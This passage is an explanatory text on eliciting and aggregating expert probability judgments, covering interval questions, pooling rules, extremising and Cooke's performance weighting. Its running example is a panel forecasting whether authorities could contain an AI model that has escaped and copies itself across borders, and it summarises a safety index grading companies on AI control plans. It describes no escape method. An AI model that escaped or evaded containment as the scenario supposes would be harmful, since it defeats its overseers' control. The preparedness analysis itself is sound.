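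- **Dates or probabilities.** Some researchers gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task by certain years, while others gave the years by which certain probabilities would be reached. The 50 percent point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second.
- **A general or a specific cause.** The median probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent. When the question specified that the cause would be human *inability to control* advanced AI, the median was 10 percent.

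The last result is logically odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, and the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. The 2022 survey had the same medians, so this was probably not a fluke. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. An organiser who asks about "failure to contain an incident because agencies lack legal powers" could get a higher number than one who asks about "failure to contain an incident".

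Choosing the better wording is difficult. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found that the date and probability versions gave different results for all its prediction questions, with no clear guidance on which was more accurate. With a small panel, the organiser can put both versions to the same expert and discuss any conflict. Suppose an expert gives a 0.4 probability of containment within 24 hours, then later gives an even chance of containment within 10 hours. These answers cannot both be right, and the expert should revise at least one before anyone uses them.

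Numbers in the question can have an even larger effect, because people often stay close to a figure they have just seen. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The median estimate was 5 percent for one version of the question and about one in 15 million for another that gave the odds of some very unlikely events as examples. AI researchers might be less affected because they know the subject and are used to numbers, but the experiment did not test them.

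### Questioning one expert

Surveys leave little time for thought. CFR's questionnaire allowed about four minutes for 14 policy questions, or roughly 17 seconds each, including the one on domestic institutions. In a formal elicitation, experts answer fewer questions and spend longer on each.

The organiser begins by giving every expert the same background material. Otherwise, two experts may disagree only because one has not heard of a new law. For the escaped model, the material might include the scenario, the relevant legal powers, the results of past exercises and a definition of containment. It should present evidence on both sides and leave out example probabilities, which can influence the experts' own estimates.

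Next, before giving any numbers, the expert writes down how the authorities might succeed and what could stop them. Psychologists have found that people who consider the opposite view are less inclined to read evidence as support for what they already believe. It can also help to name both outcomes in the question, as in "How likely are the authorities to contain the incident rather than fail to contain it?" In experiments, people gave more accurate probabilities when the alternative was explicit.

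If the answer is a quantity, the organiser can then use the *four-step question*, which the IDEA protocol also uses. For the time until someone detects an incident, it would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of hours?
2. Realistically, what is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

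An expert might answer 4 hours, 60 hours, 16 hours and 70 percent. In the older three-step format, the organiser usually fixes the confidence level and the expert gives a range to match, as *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* explains. In the four-step version, the expert chooses the range first and then states how confident they are that it contains the true value.

Different experts will state different levels of confidence, so the organiser has to convert their ranges to a common level, such as 80 percent. The usual method stretches or shrinks each side of the range around the best guess. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the desired confidence, the new limits are:

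- lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*
- upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

The example becomes a range from about 2 to 66 hours. This range is a convenient approximation, not the expert's own belief. If the same expert had been only 50 percent confident, the lower limit would have been minus 3 hours. The organiser should therefore show experts their converted ranges and let them make corrections.

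### Does the four-step question work?

The format is meant to reduce overconfidence, which is severe when people just state a range. According to Haran, ranges that people are 90 percent sure about typically contain the right answer about half the time. Asking for the two ends separately helps. Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which 80 percent ranges contained the truth 39 percent of the time when people gave the whole range at once, and 57 percent when they gave each end separately.

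In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues tested the four-step format on specialists. Across three studies, 79 experts estimated rates of infectious disease or the size of marine invertebrate populations. Their 80 percent ranges contained the truth 68.1 percent of the time, so they were still overconfident, but less so than experts in earlier research. Two of the studies suggested that the four-step format was better than the three-step one by 0.61 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit may be very small.

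There is less support for asking experts to give a range before a best guess. The theory is that thinking about extremes first brings more evidence to mind and stops people from anchoring on their best guess. Researchers tested this in three online experiments with Canadian and American adults, some of whom gave the best guess first and some last. The order had no significant effect on the accuracy of the best guess in eight of nine comparisons. Pooling the experiments showed a small benefit from starting with the range (0.285 standard deviations), but the order made no detectable difference to overconfidence. After conversion to 80 percent confidence, the ranges contained the truth 62 to 67 percent of the time.

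These participants were members of the public answering general questions, so specialists might benefit more. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also suggests asking for the lower limit, upper limit and median separately, but it found very little empirical evidence for or against such specific choices. Starting with the range adds no work if the organiser needs one anyway, and asking about each limit separately seems well worth the extra effort.

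The format has a more serious limitation for questions about preparedness. An expert's range for the number of hours until detection can be checked against the true number from an exercise. If the question is whether the authorities will contain a particular incident, the outcome is only yes or no, and no later event reveals a "true probability" to compare with a range of 0.2 to 0.5. An expert can still give a lowest, highest and best probability, and the width of the range may show how firmly the expert holds the view. But nobody can check the answer to the fourth question, and only the best probability can receive a Brier score.

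## Equal weighting and the choice of averaging rule

Even when experts A, B and C get equal weight, the panel's estimate depends on how their probabilities are averaged. A puts the probability that society is adequately prepared at 0.9025, and B and C each put it at 0.285. The median is 0.285, the arithmetic mean is about 0.49, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 0.53. Adequate preparedness is therefore more likely than not under the geometric mean of odds, but not under the median or the arithmetic mean.

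### Four ways to average

The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average. If experts 1 to *n* give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and have weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to 1, the pooled probability is *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ. Under equal weighting, every weight is 1/*n*.

The *logarithmic pool* uses a geometric average instead. For a yes/no question, it is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A's odds are 0.9025/0.0975, or 9.26, while B's and C's are each 0.399. Multiplying the three gives 1.47, and the cube root is 1.14. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 1.14/2.14, or 0.53. The result is above 0.5 because A's odds are more than nine to one in favour, while B's and C's odds, each about 2.5 to one against, multiply to only about 6.3 to one against.

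| Rule with equal weights | Formula | Panel's result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic pool | *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the *n*th root of the product of the experts' odds | 0.53 |
| Median | The middle probability, or the mean of the middle two if *n* is even | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the *k* highest and *k* lowest, then average the other *n* − 2*k* | 0.29 with *k* = 1 |

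The median would be 0.285 whether A said 0.3 or 0.99, so it does not reflect how confident A is. With three experts, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest answers is the same as the median. In a panel of nine, with three people giving each of A's, B's and C's answers, a trimmed mean that drops two answers from each end is 0.41, while the median is still 0.285.

An organiser who plans to score the pooled probability can choose the averaging rule based on the scoring rule. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) links each scoring rule to a pooling rule. Suppose the minister picked one of the three experts at random and adopted that person's probability. The expected Brier score would be 0.344 if preparedness proved adequate and 0.326 if it did not. Using the arithmetic mean instead would lower the score by 0.085 in both cases, and no other number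 guarantees as large an improvement.

The logarithmic pool has the same advantage under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. That penalty is much larger for a confident mistake. Someone who cares about the difference between a 1 percent risk and a 0.01 percent risk therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic score and the logarithmic pool.

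### Agreement, new evidence and zeros

If everyone on a panel gives an outcome the same probability, it seems natural for the pooled probability to match. All four rules do this for a single yes/no question, but the logarithmic pool may not when there are more than two outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, show this with forecasts of heavy rain, light rain and no rain, and the same can happen with forecasts of preparedness.

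Suppose two experts both give containment a probability of 0.5 but disagree about why it might fail. One gives 0.45 to late detection and 0.05 to missing legal powers, and the other gives the reverse. If the organiser asks only whether containment will succeed or fail, the logarithmic pool gives containment 0.5. If the organiser instead pools containment and the two kinds of failure as three separate outcomes, the geometric means are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15. These add up to 0.8, so the organiser has to divide each by 0.8, which raises the probability of containment to 0.625. The increase comes entirely from splitting failure into two outcomes, since both experts still give containment 0.5.

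Pooling each outcome separately can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. In an example from the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 0.5 to a different event and 0.25 to the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 0.325, for a total of 0.975. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, for the correct total of 1. The median does worst, giving each event 0.25, for a total of 0.75. A commenter suggested rescaling the numbers to add up to 1. The reply was that the probability of one event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

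The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than the arithmetic mean. Suppose all three panelists accept that the agencies have a 0.8 chance of passing an exercise if preparedness is adequate and a 0.4 chance if it is not. The agencies pass, so each panelist doubles their odds that preparedness is adequate. A moves to 0.95 and B and C to 0.44, for an arithmetic mean of 0.61. If the organiser had instead averaged the original probabilities and then doubled the odds, the result would have been 0.66. The logarithmic pool gives 0.69 whether the organiser pools before or after the update. Statisticians call this independence from the order of pooling and updating *external Bayesianity*.

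Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that experts should always keep the same weights after new evidence arrives, because the evidence also shows who was better at anticipating it. Before the exercise, A thought the agencies had a 0.76 chance of passing, while B and C each thought 0.51. If the organiser multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave and rescales, A's weight rises to 0.43 and the other two fall to 0.29. The weighted arithmetic mean of the updated probabilities is then 0.66, the same as if the organiser had pooled first and then updated. The linear pool can therefore give the same result in either order, but only if the organiser gives up equal weights.

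The rules also differ in how much one person can change the result. If C had given adequate preparedness a probability of zero, the arithmetic mean would fall from 0.49 to 0.40, but the logarithmic pool would fall to zero, whatever A and B thought. Replacing the zero with a tiny number only partly solves the problem. The logarithmic pool would be 0.067 if C said one in 10,000 and 0.015 if C said one in a million. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection. The arithmetic mean would be about 0.40 in both cases.

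It would be convenient if some rule had every desirable property, but there is none. Elkin and Pettigrew list four requirements that are impossible to satisfy together when there are three or more outcomes:

- If every expert gives an event the same probability, the pool gives it that probability too.
- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
- No single expert's opinion always becomes the group's opinion.
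- Updating on new evidence gives the same result before pooling as after it.

The linear pool is the only kind of rule that always meets the requirements about agreement and separate events, but it fails the evidence requirement unless one expert has all the weight. The impossibility does not apply to a single yes/no question, for which the logarithmic pool meets all four requirements. It does apply to the panel's standard, which has four possible outcomes because detection and containment can each succeed or fail. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) adds that linear pooling usually makes two events dependent even when every expert considers them independent, which matters for a verdict that combines D and R.

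### When to move the pool away from 0.5

An average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, but sometimes the best answer lies outside that range. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97 percent confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96 percent confident. It seems the doctor should become more confident, not less.

*Extremising* corrects for this. The organiser raises the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 0.5. A pooled probability *p* becomes *p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). With *a* = 2, 0.8 becomes 0.94 and 0.2 becomes 0.06.

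The clearest justification for a combined probability more extreme than any expert's own is that the experts have different evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who start at 50 percent, gather independent evidence and both end at 25 percent. Each expert's evidence favours the negative answer by three to one. The combined evidence favours it by nine to one, so someone who had all of it would say 10 percent.

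The right adjustment depends on the experts' starting point as well as their evidence. If both experts had started at 10 percent and moved up to 25 percent, their combined evidence would justify 50 percent, but the formula above would instead lower the estimate below 25 percent. An organiser who wants to extremise therefore needs a rough estimate of what the experts would have thought without their separate evidence, and for AI preparedness there is no obvious figure.

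Extremising can also correct the forecasts of a group that has been too cautious on earlier questions. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules using about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. An extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score. But the right exponent varies between groups. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, an exponent of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score, while 1.5 improved the forecasts on a set of recent questions. The site's users were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so an exponent that suited their old forecasts would have been too strong for newer ones.

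A preparedness panel usually has no track record from which to estimate the exponent, and its experts usually share some evidence. Extremising would also make the result depend more on the choice of averaging rule. With an exponent of 2.5, the panel's arithmetic mean would move from 0.49 to 0.48, its logarithmic pool from 0.53 to 0.58, and its median from 0.29 to 0.09.

### The dispute over AI risk estimates

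The averaging rule matters most when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, as they often do for AI risk. In 2022, 42 people interested in the subject gave a probability for each step in a chain of events leading to catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system. A simulation picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. The arithmetic mean of the resulting probabilities was 9.7 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds was equivalent to a probability of about 1.6 percent.

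Neither figure is a good summary of what the respondents believed. Combining one person's answer to one step with another person's answer to the next treats the steps as unrelated, although someone who is pessimistic about one may well be pessimistic about several. It would have been better to multiply each respondent's own answers and then average the 42 results, though the organiser would still have to choose which kind of average to use.

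Supporters of the geometric mean of odds argue that the arithmetic mean discards information. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 10 percent, while an insider with better information puts it at one in 1,000. If the insider instead says one in 10,000, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.05 to 5.005 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04 to 0.33 percent. The geometric mean of odds was also more accurate than the arithmetic mean in Satopää and colleagues' comparison, even without extremising, and on the Metaculus questions, where its Brier score was 0.130 against 0.138 (lower is better). Most of the Metaculus questions were about events much less unusual than an AI catastrophe, so this is modest support.

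*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. For example, two experts might predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10 percent to one particular sequence. The second expert's number is less extreme, but only that expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin. The essay also points out that an unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount if it gives a small enough probability, but can move an average of probabilities only by a limited amount.

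That limit does not always prevent absurd results. A commenter on the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who says one in 10. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million.

The best rule depends partly on why the experts disagree. If each relies on a different model and exactly one model is right, but nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct because it weights each model's answer by the chance that the model is right. Another commenter on the essay simulated experts who watched the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. Those with extreme forecasts had usually seen more evidence, and averaging log odds worked better across a wide range of settings. Members of a preparedness panel probably differ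 both in their theories of how institutions fail and in how much inside knowledge they have.

The choice of rule also depends on how the estimate will be used. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 million pounds and would prevent a loss of 500 million. One expert puts the chance of that loss at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. The safeguard's expected benefit is about 25 million pounds with the arithmetic mean, but only about 5 million, less than its cost, with the geometric mean of odds. If there is a real possibility that the more worried expert is right, rejecting the safeguard seems reckless. The arithmetic mean is therefore the safer default for spending decisions about severe harm, at least when the organisers have no good reason to distrust the highest estimates. As with the adequacy threshold, they should choose the rule before they see the answers.

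### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Some experts are surely better than others, and giving them more weight should improve the combined judgment, but it is hard to know which experts deserve it. The choice of weights can change the result. Raising A's weight from a third to a half, and dividing the rest between B and C, would move the panel's arithmetic mean from 0.49 to 0.59.

Suppose two experts estimate how many hours it will take to detect an incident. Their errors are independent and average zero, with a variance of 1 for the first expert and 1.5 for the second. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which makes them 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted average then has an error variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only about 4 percent higher.

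Now suppose the organiser has to estimate the weights. If the first expert's weight is wrong by *e*, the error variance becomes 0.6 + 2.5*e*². Equal weights correspond to an error of 0.1, so estimated weights are better only if their error is typically smaller. If the experts' errors follow a normal distribution, the organiser would need about two dozen seed questions before estimated weights did better on average than equal weights.

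The best weights are harder to estimate for larger panels because they also depend on how closely the experts' errors are related. The organiser would have to estimate 10 variances and 45 correlations for 10 experts, and 50 variances and 1,225 correlations for 50 experts. Equal weights require no estimates, which is a large advantage when there are few seed questions.

Equal weights can still perform poorly when experts differ greatly in accuracy. If one expert's error variance is nine times the other's, the best weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and equal weights produce an error variance nearly three times as large as necessary. Some useful weights require no record of accuracy. On Metaculus, giving more weight to recently updated forecasts improved the arithmetic mean's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, a larger gain than switching to the geometric mean of odds. A panel can get much of that benefit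 by asking all its experts to update their answers on the same day. Whether seed questions can identify better experts reliably enough to justify weighting by accuracy is an empirical question.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Averaging works because one expert's mistakes partly cancel another's. They do not cancel if everyone makes the same mistake, for instance by trusting the same official's account of an exercise.

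Suppose each of *n* experts has the same error variance *v*, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. The error variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* experts with independent errors would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective size:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 50/25.5, or about two. Ten experts would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, so the other 40 add almost nothing. The effective size never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the panel. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, the 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' study would be equivalent to fewer than 10 independent ones.

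Recruiting different kinds of experts is therefore much better than recruiting more of the same kind. Suppose the organiser replaces 25 of the 50 experts with people from another field, and the two groups' errors are unrelated, while the correlation within each group stays at 0.5. The effective size roughly doubles, from 2.0 to 3.8. Real groups' errors are unlikely to be completely unrelated, but the potential gain is a good reason to include emergency planners on a panel of AI researchers.

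Shared errors also make a panel look more certain than it is. A statistician who treats 50 experts as independent will calculate the standard error of their average from the spread of their answers. But a mistake that everyone makes moves all the answers together without increasing the spread. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, the true standard error is about seven times the calculated one.

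The formula is better for planning a panel than for correcting its results, because nobody can measure *r* until questions resolve. Experts may give similar answers because they are all right, so agreement does not prove that their errors are correlated. Organisers can at least ask which reports, data and colleagues each expert relied on. If most experts name the same source, extremising is a bad idea, because it would count that source's evidence several times.

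### A panel that grades AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent example of averaged expert judgments. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven reviewers gave nine AI companies letter grades in six domains, from risk assessment to existential safety. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

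Reviewers count equally within a domain, but not necessarily in the overall grade, because each reviewed only domains relevant to their expertise. With six equally weighted domains, if two people grade one domain and five grade another, each grade in the first counts for a twelfth of the overall score and each in the second for a thirtieth. Weighting the domains equally is also a choice. Information sharing, with 10 indicators, counts as much as existential safety, with four.

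Averaging across domains lets a strength in one offset a weakness in another. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. If good control is essential, being open about lacking it does not make up for the lack. Grading each company by its weakest domain would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

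The overall grade also depends on how the average is converted back to a letter. OpenAI's average was 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The institute's table gives the company a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the institute's discussion of the results gives it a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C. The overall letters in the table are consistent with rounding down. Under that rule, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail with 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33. If the institute had used the nearest letter, xAI and DeepSeek would have received a D−, which is worth 0.7, and only Mistral would have failed.

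The institute publishes the averages but keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank, but it prevents outsiders from calculating a median or seeing how much the reviewers disagreed. For example, an A and an F produce the same average as two Cs.

The seven reviewers also share a source of error, because they all worked from evidence sheets that Future of Life Institute staff had compiled, mostly from public documents. Five of the nine companies also provided survey answers, and the institute says it could not independently verify companies' claims. If a company's documents describe a safeguard that does not work, all seven reviewers may give it too much credit, and averaging their grades will not correct the mistake.

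## Weighting experts by measured performance

Equal weights ignore any evidence that some experts judge better than others. Cooke's Classical Model (1991) gets that evidence from seed questions, which experts answer alongside the target questions the organisers care about. The arithmetic is manageable, but for AI preparedness it is harder to find seed questions that measure the right skill.

### The accuracy score

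*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes a version in which experts answer every question with three numbers, their 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles. Suppose the question is how many hours will pass before someone detects an incident, and an expert answers 20, 40 and 80. The expert thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the time is 20 hours or less, a 50 percent chance that it is 40 or less, and a 95 percent chance that it is 80 or less. The three numbers divide the possible times into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

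If those probabilities are right, about 5 percent of the true answers to many such questions will fall in the lowest interval, 45 percent in the next, and so on. The model measures how far an expert's results depart from this pattern. With *N* seed questions, and *s*₁ to *s*₄ as the shares of true answers in the four intervals, the mismatch is:

*G* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

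An empty interval adds nothing to *G*. The accuracy score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *G*. This is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck.

If the true answers to ten questions fall 2, 4, 3 and 1 times in an expert's four intervals, the sum in the brackets is 0.178, so *G* is 20 × 0.178 = 3.56 and the accuracy score is 0.31. For an expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, the sum is 0.751, *G* is 15.0, and the score is 0.002. The first score is more than 170 times the second, although the experts differ by only three surprises in ten questions.

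| True answers in the four intervals | Answers outside the 90 percent range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

An expert with no surprises scores lower than an expert with two, because ranges that always contain the truth are probably too wide. The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, since a score of 1 would require half an answer in each outer interval.

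The score does not measure how close an expert's median is to the truth, which can produce odd results. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two experts who give the same ranges for ten questions. One scores 0.83. The other has four medians that are exactly right, but an exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the median. That expert's counts of true answers across the four intervals are therefore 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score drops to 0.39. They conclude that organisers should not read much into such differences, and that scores are more useful for spotting experts who are clearly poor.

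### Information, weights and the cut-off

An expert could achieve good accuracy by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore also calculates an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the possible range.

For each question, the organiser finds the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and, for a seed, the true answer. The organiser then extends this range by 10 percent at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of the extended range that an expert's four intervals occupy, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are their probabilities, the information score for that question is:

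*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

Suppose the panel's values run from 10 to 110 hours, which makes the extended range 0 to 120. The expert who answered 20, 40 and 80 gets an information score of 0.43. An expert who answered 30, 40 and 60, with a range half as wide, gets 1.01. An expert's overall information score is the average over all the seeds.

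The weight is the accuracy score times the information score, provided that accuracy reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. If *C* is the accuracy score and *α* the cut-off:

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ *α*, and *w* = 0 if *C* < *α*

Accuracy affects this product much more than information does. If the expert with an accuracy score of 0.31 has an average information score of 0.43, and the expert with 0.002 has 1.01, the second expert gets only about 1 percent of the combined weight despite being more than twice as informative. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

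The last step is to combine the experts' distributions in a linear pool, which is a weighted average. The organiser first turns each expert's quantiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability of each interval evenly across that interval. In this example, the first expert's distribution gives a 0.275 chance that detection takes more than 60 hours, and the second expert's gives a 0.05 chance. The pooled probability is 0.27 with performance weights and 0.16 with equal weights.

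Cooke lists three ways to choose the cut-off. The organiser can set it low enough to include everyone, use a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or try every level and keep the one that gives the pool the best combined score on the seeds. The last option usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Experts with no weight can still affect the result, because their answers help set the range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets in which removing one such expert lowered the pool's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3.

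Another variant calculates information separately for each question. An emergency planner who knows little about monitoring software could then give a wide range on that subject and automatically count for less there. This would suit a preparedness panel, as long as its members recognise what they do not know.

### Does the product prevent strategic answers?

Cooke rejects choosing whatever weights give the pool the best score, because those weights often bear little relation to how well each expert performed, and because experts might tilt their answers to get the result they want. Weighting each expert by accuracy multiplied by information is meant to reward honest answers. An expert who states ranges narrower than their real beliefs raises their information score but should expect more true values to fall outside those ranges, which quickly ruins their accuracy score. Stating wider ranges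 lowers the information score and, over enough questions, the accuracy score too. With the cut-off in place, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating the quantiles they actually believe.

The guarantee that honesty gives the best expected score holds only in the long run, and it can fail with ten seed questions. Suppose an expert's honest 90 percent range for a question is 20 to 80 hours and their honest 80 percent range is 23 to 69. If the expert gives the narrower range as their 90 percent range on ten independent questions like this, their expected accuracy score falls from 0.44 to 0.36, but their information score rises from 0.43 to 0.63. The expected product of the two rises from 0.19 to 0.22, so the expert gains by exaggerating their confidence. A cut-off of 0.05 barely changes these figures.

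Using more seed questions removes the temptation. If a fifth of the answers fall outside the stated ranges, half above and half below, the accuracy score is 0.83 with ten seed questions but 0.03 with a hundred.

The rule also rewards honesty only on the seed questions. An expert who recognises them could answer truthfully, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate on the target question. Seeds are harder to recognise when they are mixed in with the targets, especially if they are about future events and so look like ordinary forecasts.

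### What weights would do to the panel's verdict

For the panel of three, the pooled probability that preparedness is adequate is 0.285 + 0.6175 × *w*, where *w* is A's share of the weight. It passes 0.5 once *w* exceeds about 0.35. Equal weights give A 0.33, so a combined score only about 7 percent higher than B's and C's would change the verdict from "probably not adequate" to "probably adequate".

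A single seed question can make a much larger difference. Suppose all three experts have the same information score, and B and C each have the pattern 2, 4, 3, 1, for an accuracy score of 0.31. If A has one surprise fewer than they do, with 1, 4, 4, 1, the pooled probability is 0.64. If A has one more, with 2, 3, 3, 2, it is 0.37, even though the experts' opinions about preparedness are the same in both cases. If the organiser then chooses the cut-off that leaves one expert with all the weight, the pooled probability becomes either 0.90 or 0.285.

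The model's weights are directly proportional to experts' accuracy scores. That makes them too precise for the evidence if scores from ten questions can identify only gross differences, as Cooke accepts and so do Hanea and Nane. A sensible check is to recalculate the verdict with each seed question left out in turn. If the pooled probability keeps crossing 0.5, the weights have not settled whether society is prepared.

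### Yes/no questions

The calculation for A, B and C also departs from the Classical Model's intended use, because the model was built for quantities and they gave probabilities of an event. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two. Someone who is good at giving ranges for response times may not be good at judging whether a response will succeed.

Cooke proposed a version of the model for yes/no events in 1991, but it has had few applications, and Excalibur, the model's standard software, does not include it. This version measures information with entropy and calculates accuracy differently. It also needs many more seeds, because a yes/no outcome provides less evidence about an expert than the position of a true value within a range. If an expert gives each of ten events a probability of 0.9, but such events happen only 70 percent of the time, there is still a 38 percent chance that at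 least eight of the ten will happen. The organiser would also need to run the same check for events that received other probabilities, such as 0.2 or 0.6.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Calibeating* (2022) points out that a forecaster of yes/no events can always achieve good calibration in the long run without any expertise, and so recommends the Brier score. Cooke objects that scores for individual events can miss obvious failures. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads should cast serious doubt on the forecasts. An organiser with enough yes/no seed questions could reasonably check both calibration and the Brier score.

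In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapt the method to use the logarithmic score, with language models as the experts and exam questions as the seeds. A model's weight in each subject is proportional to e to the power *S*, where *S* is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers in that subject. On a hard multiple-choice benchmark, seven models of mixed ability combined with these weights answered 87.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 83.8 percent with equal weights. The best single model got 88.0 percent, so most of the gain probably came from giving the weaker models less influence.

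These weights are much closer to equal than Cooke's, but a single seed question could still change the three-expert verdict. Suppose A, B and C give identical answers to nine of ten yes/no seed questions, and on the tenth A gives the actual outcome twice the probability that B and C do. A's weight rises to 0.349, just enough to push the pooled probability over 0.5.

It may be better to turn the target into a quantity. The organiser can ask how many hours the authorities would need to shut down the last copy of an escaped model, rather than whether they could contain it. The pooled distribution then gives the probability that they would meet any given deadline, and seed questions about response times have the same form as the target. An expert who thinks containment might never happen cannot fully express that view in hours, so the organiser would have to ask about that possibility separately.

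### Seed questions for AI preparedness

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by whether they concern the same field as the target question or a neighbouring one, and by whether their answers already exist or will only emerge later. They prefer questions from the same field with future answers, and use questions from a neighbouring field with existing answers only as a last resort. Seed questions for AI preparedness could plausibly come from at least four sources.

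| Seed question | Relevance to preparedness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many hours will the response team take to contain a simulated AI incident in next month's exercise? | High, since it tests the actual institutions | Exercises are rare, and participants may prepare specially |
| How many hours passed between discovery and containment in a given cyberattack? | Moderate, since some of the same teams would respond | The attackers were people, and experts may remember the case |
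| What will the next AI model score on a test of dangerous capabilities? | Low, since it concerns the threat and not the response | The result may say little about harm outside the test |
| How many months will pass before a proposed AI law takes effect? | Moderate, since containment may need new legal powers | The answer may arrive too late, and a power on paper may go unused |

Cyber incidents offer the most material for testing experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of vulnerability databases and breach reports, while biosecurity experts have no comparable record of attacks. But a panel chosen for its knowledge of ransomware could score very well and still know little about an AI system that copies itself across borders.

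Evaluation results are also plentiful and quick to arrive. Scoring experts against them would mostly measure how well they understand AI progress, which would favour AI researchers over emergency planners. Jackson and colleagues also caution that evaluation results are an imperfect guide to real-world risk, because developers run most tests in simplified conditions without opponents who adapt.

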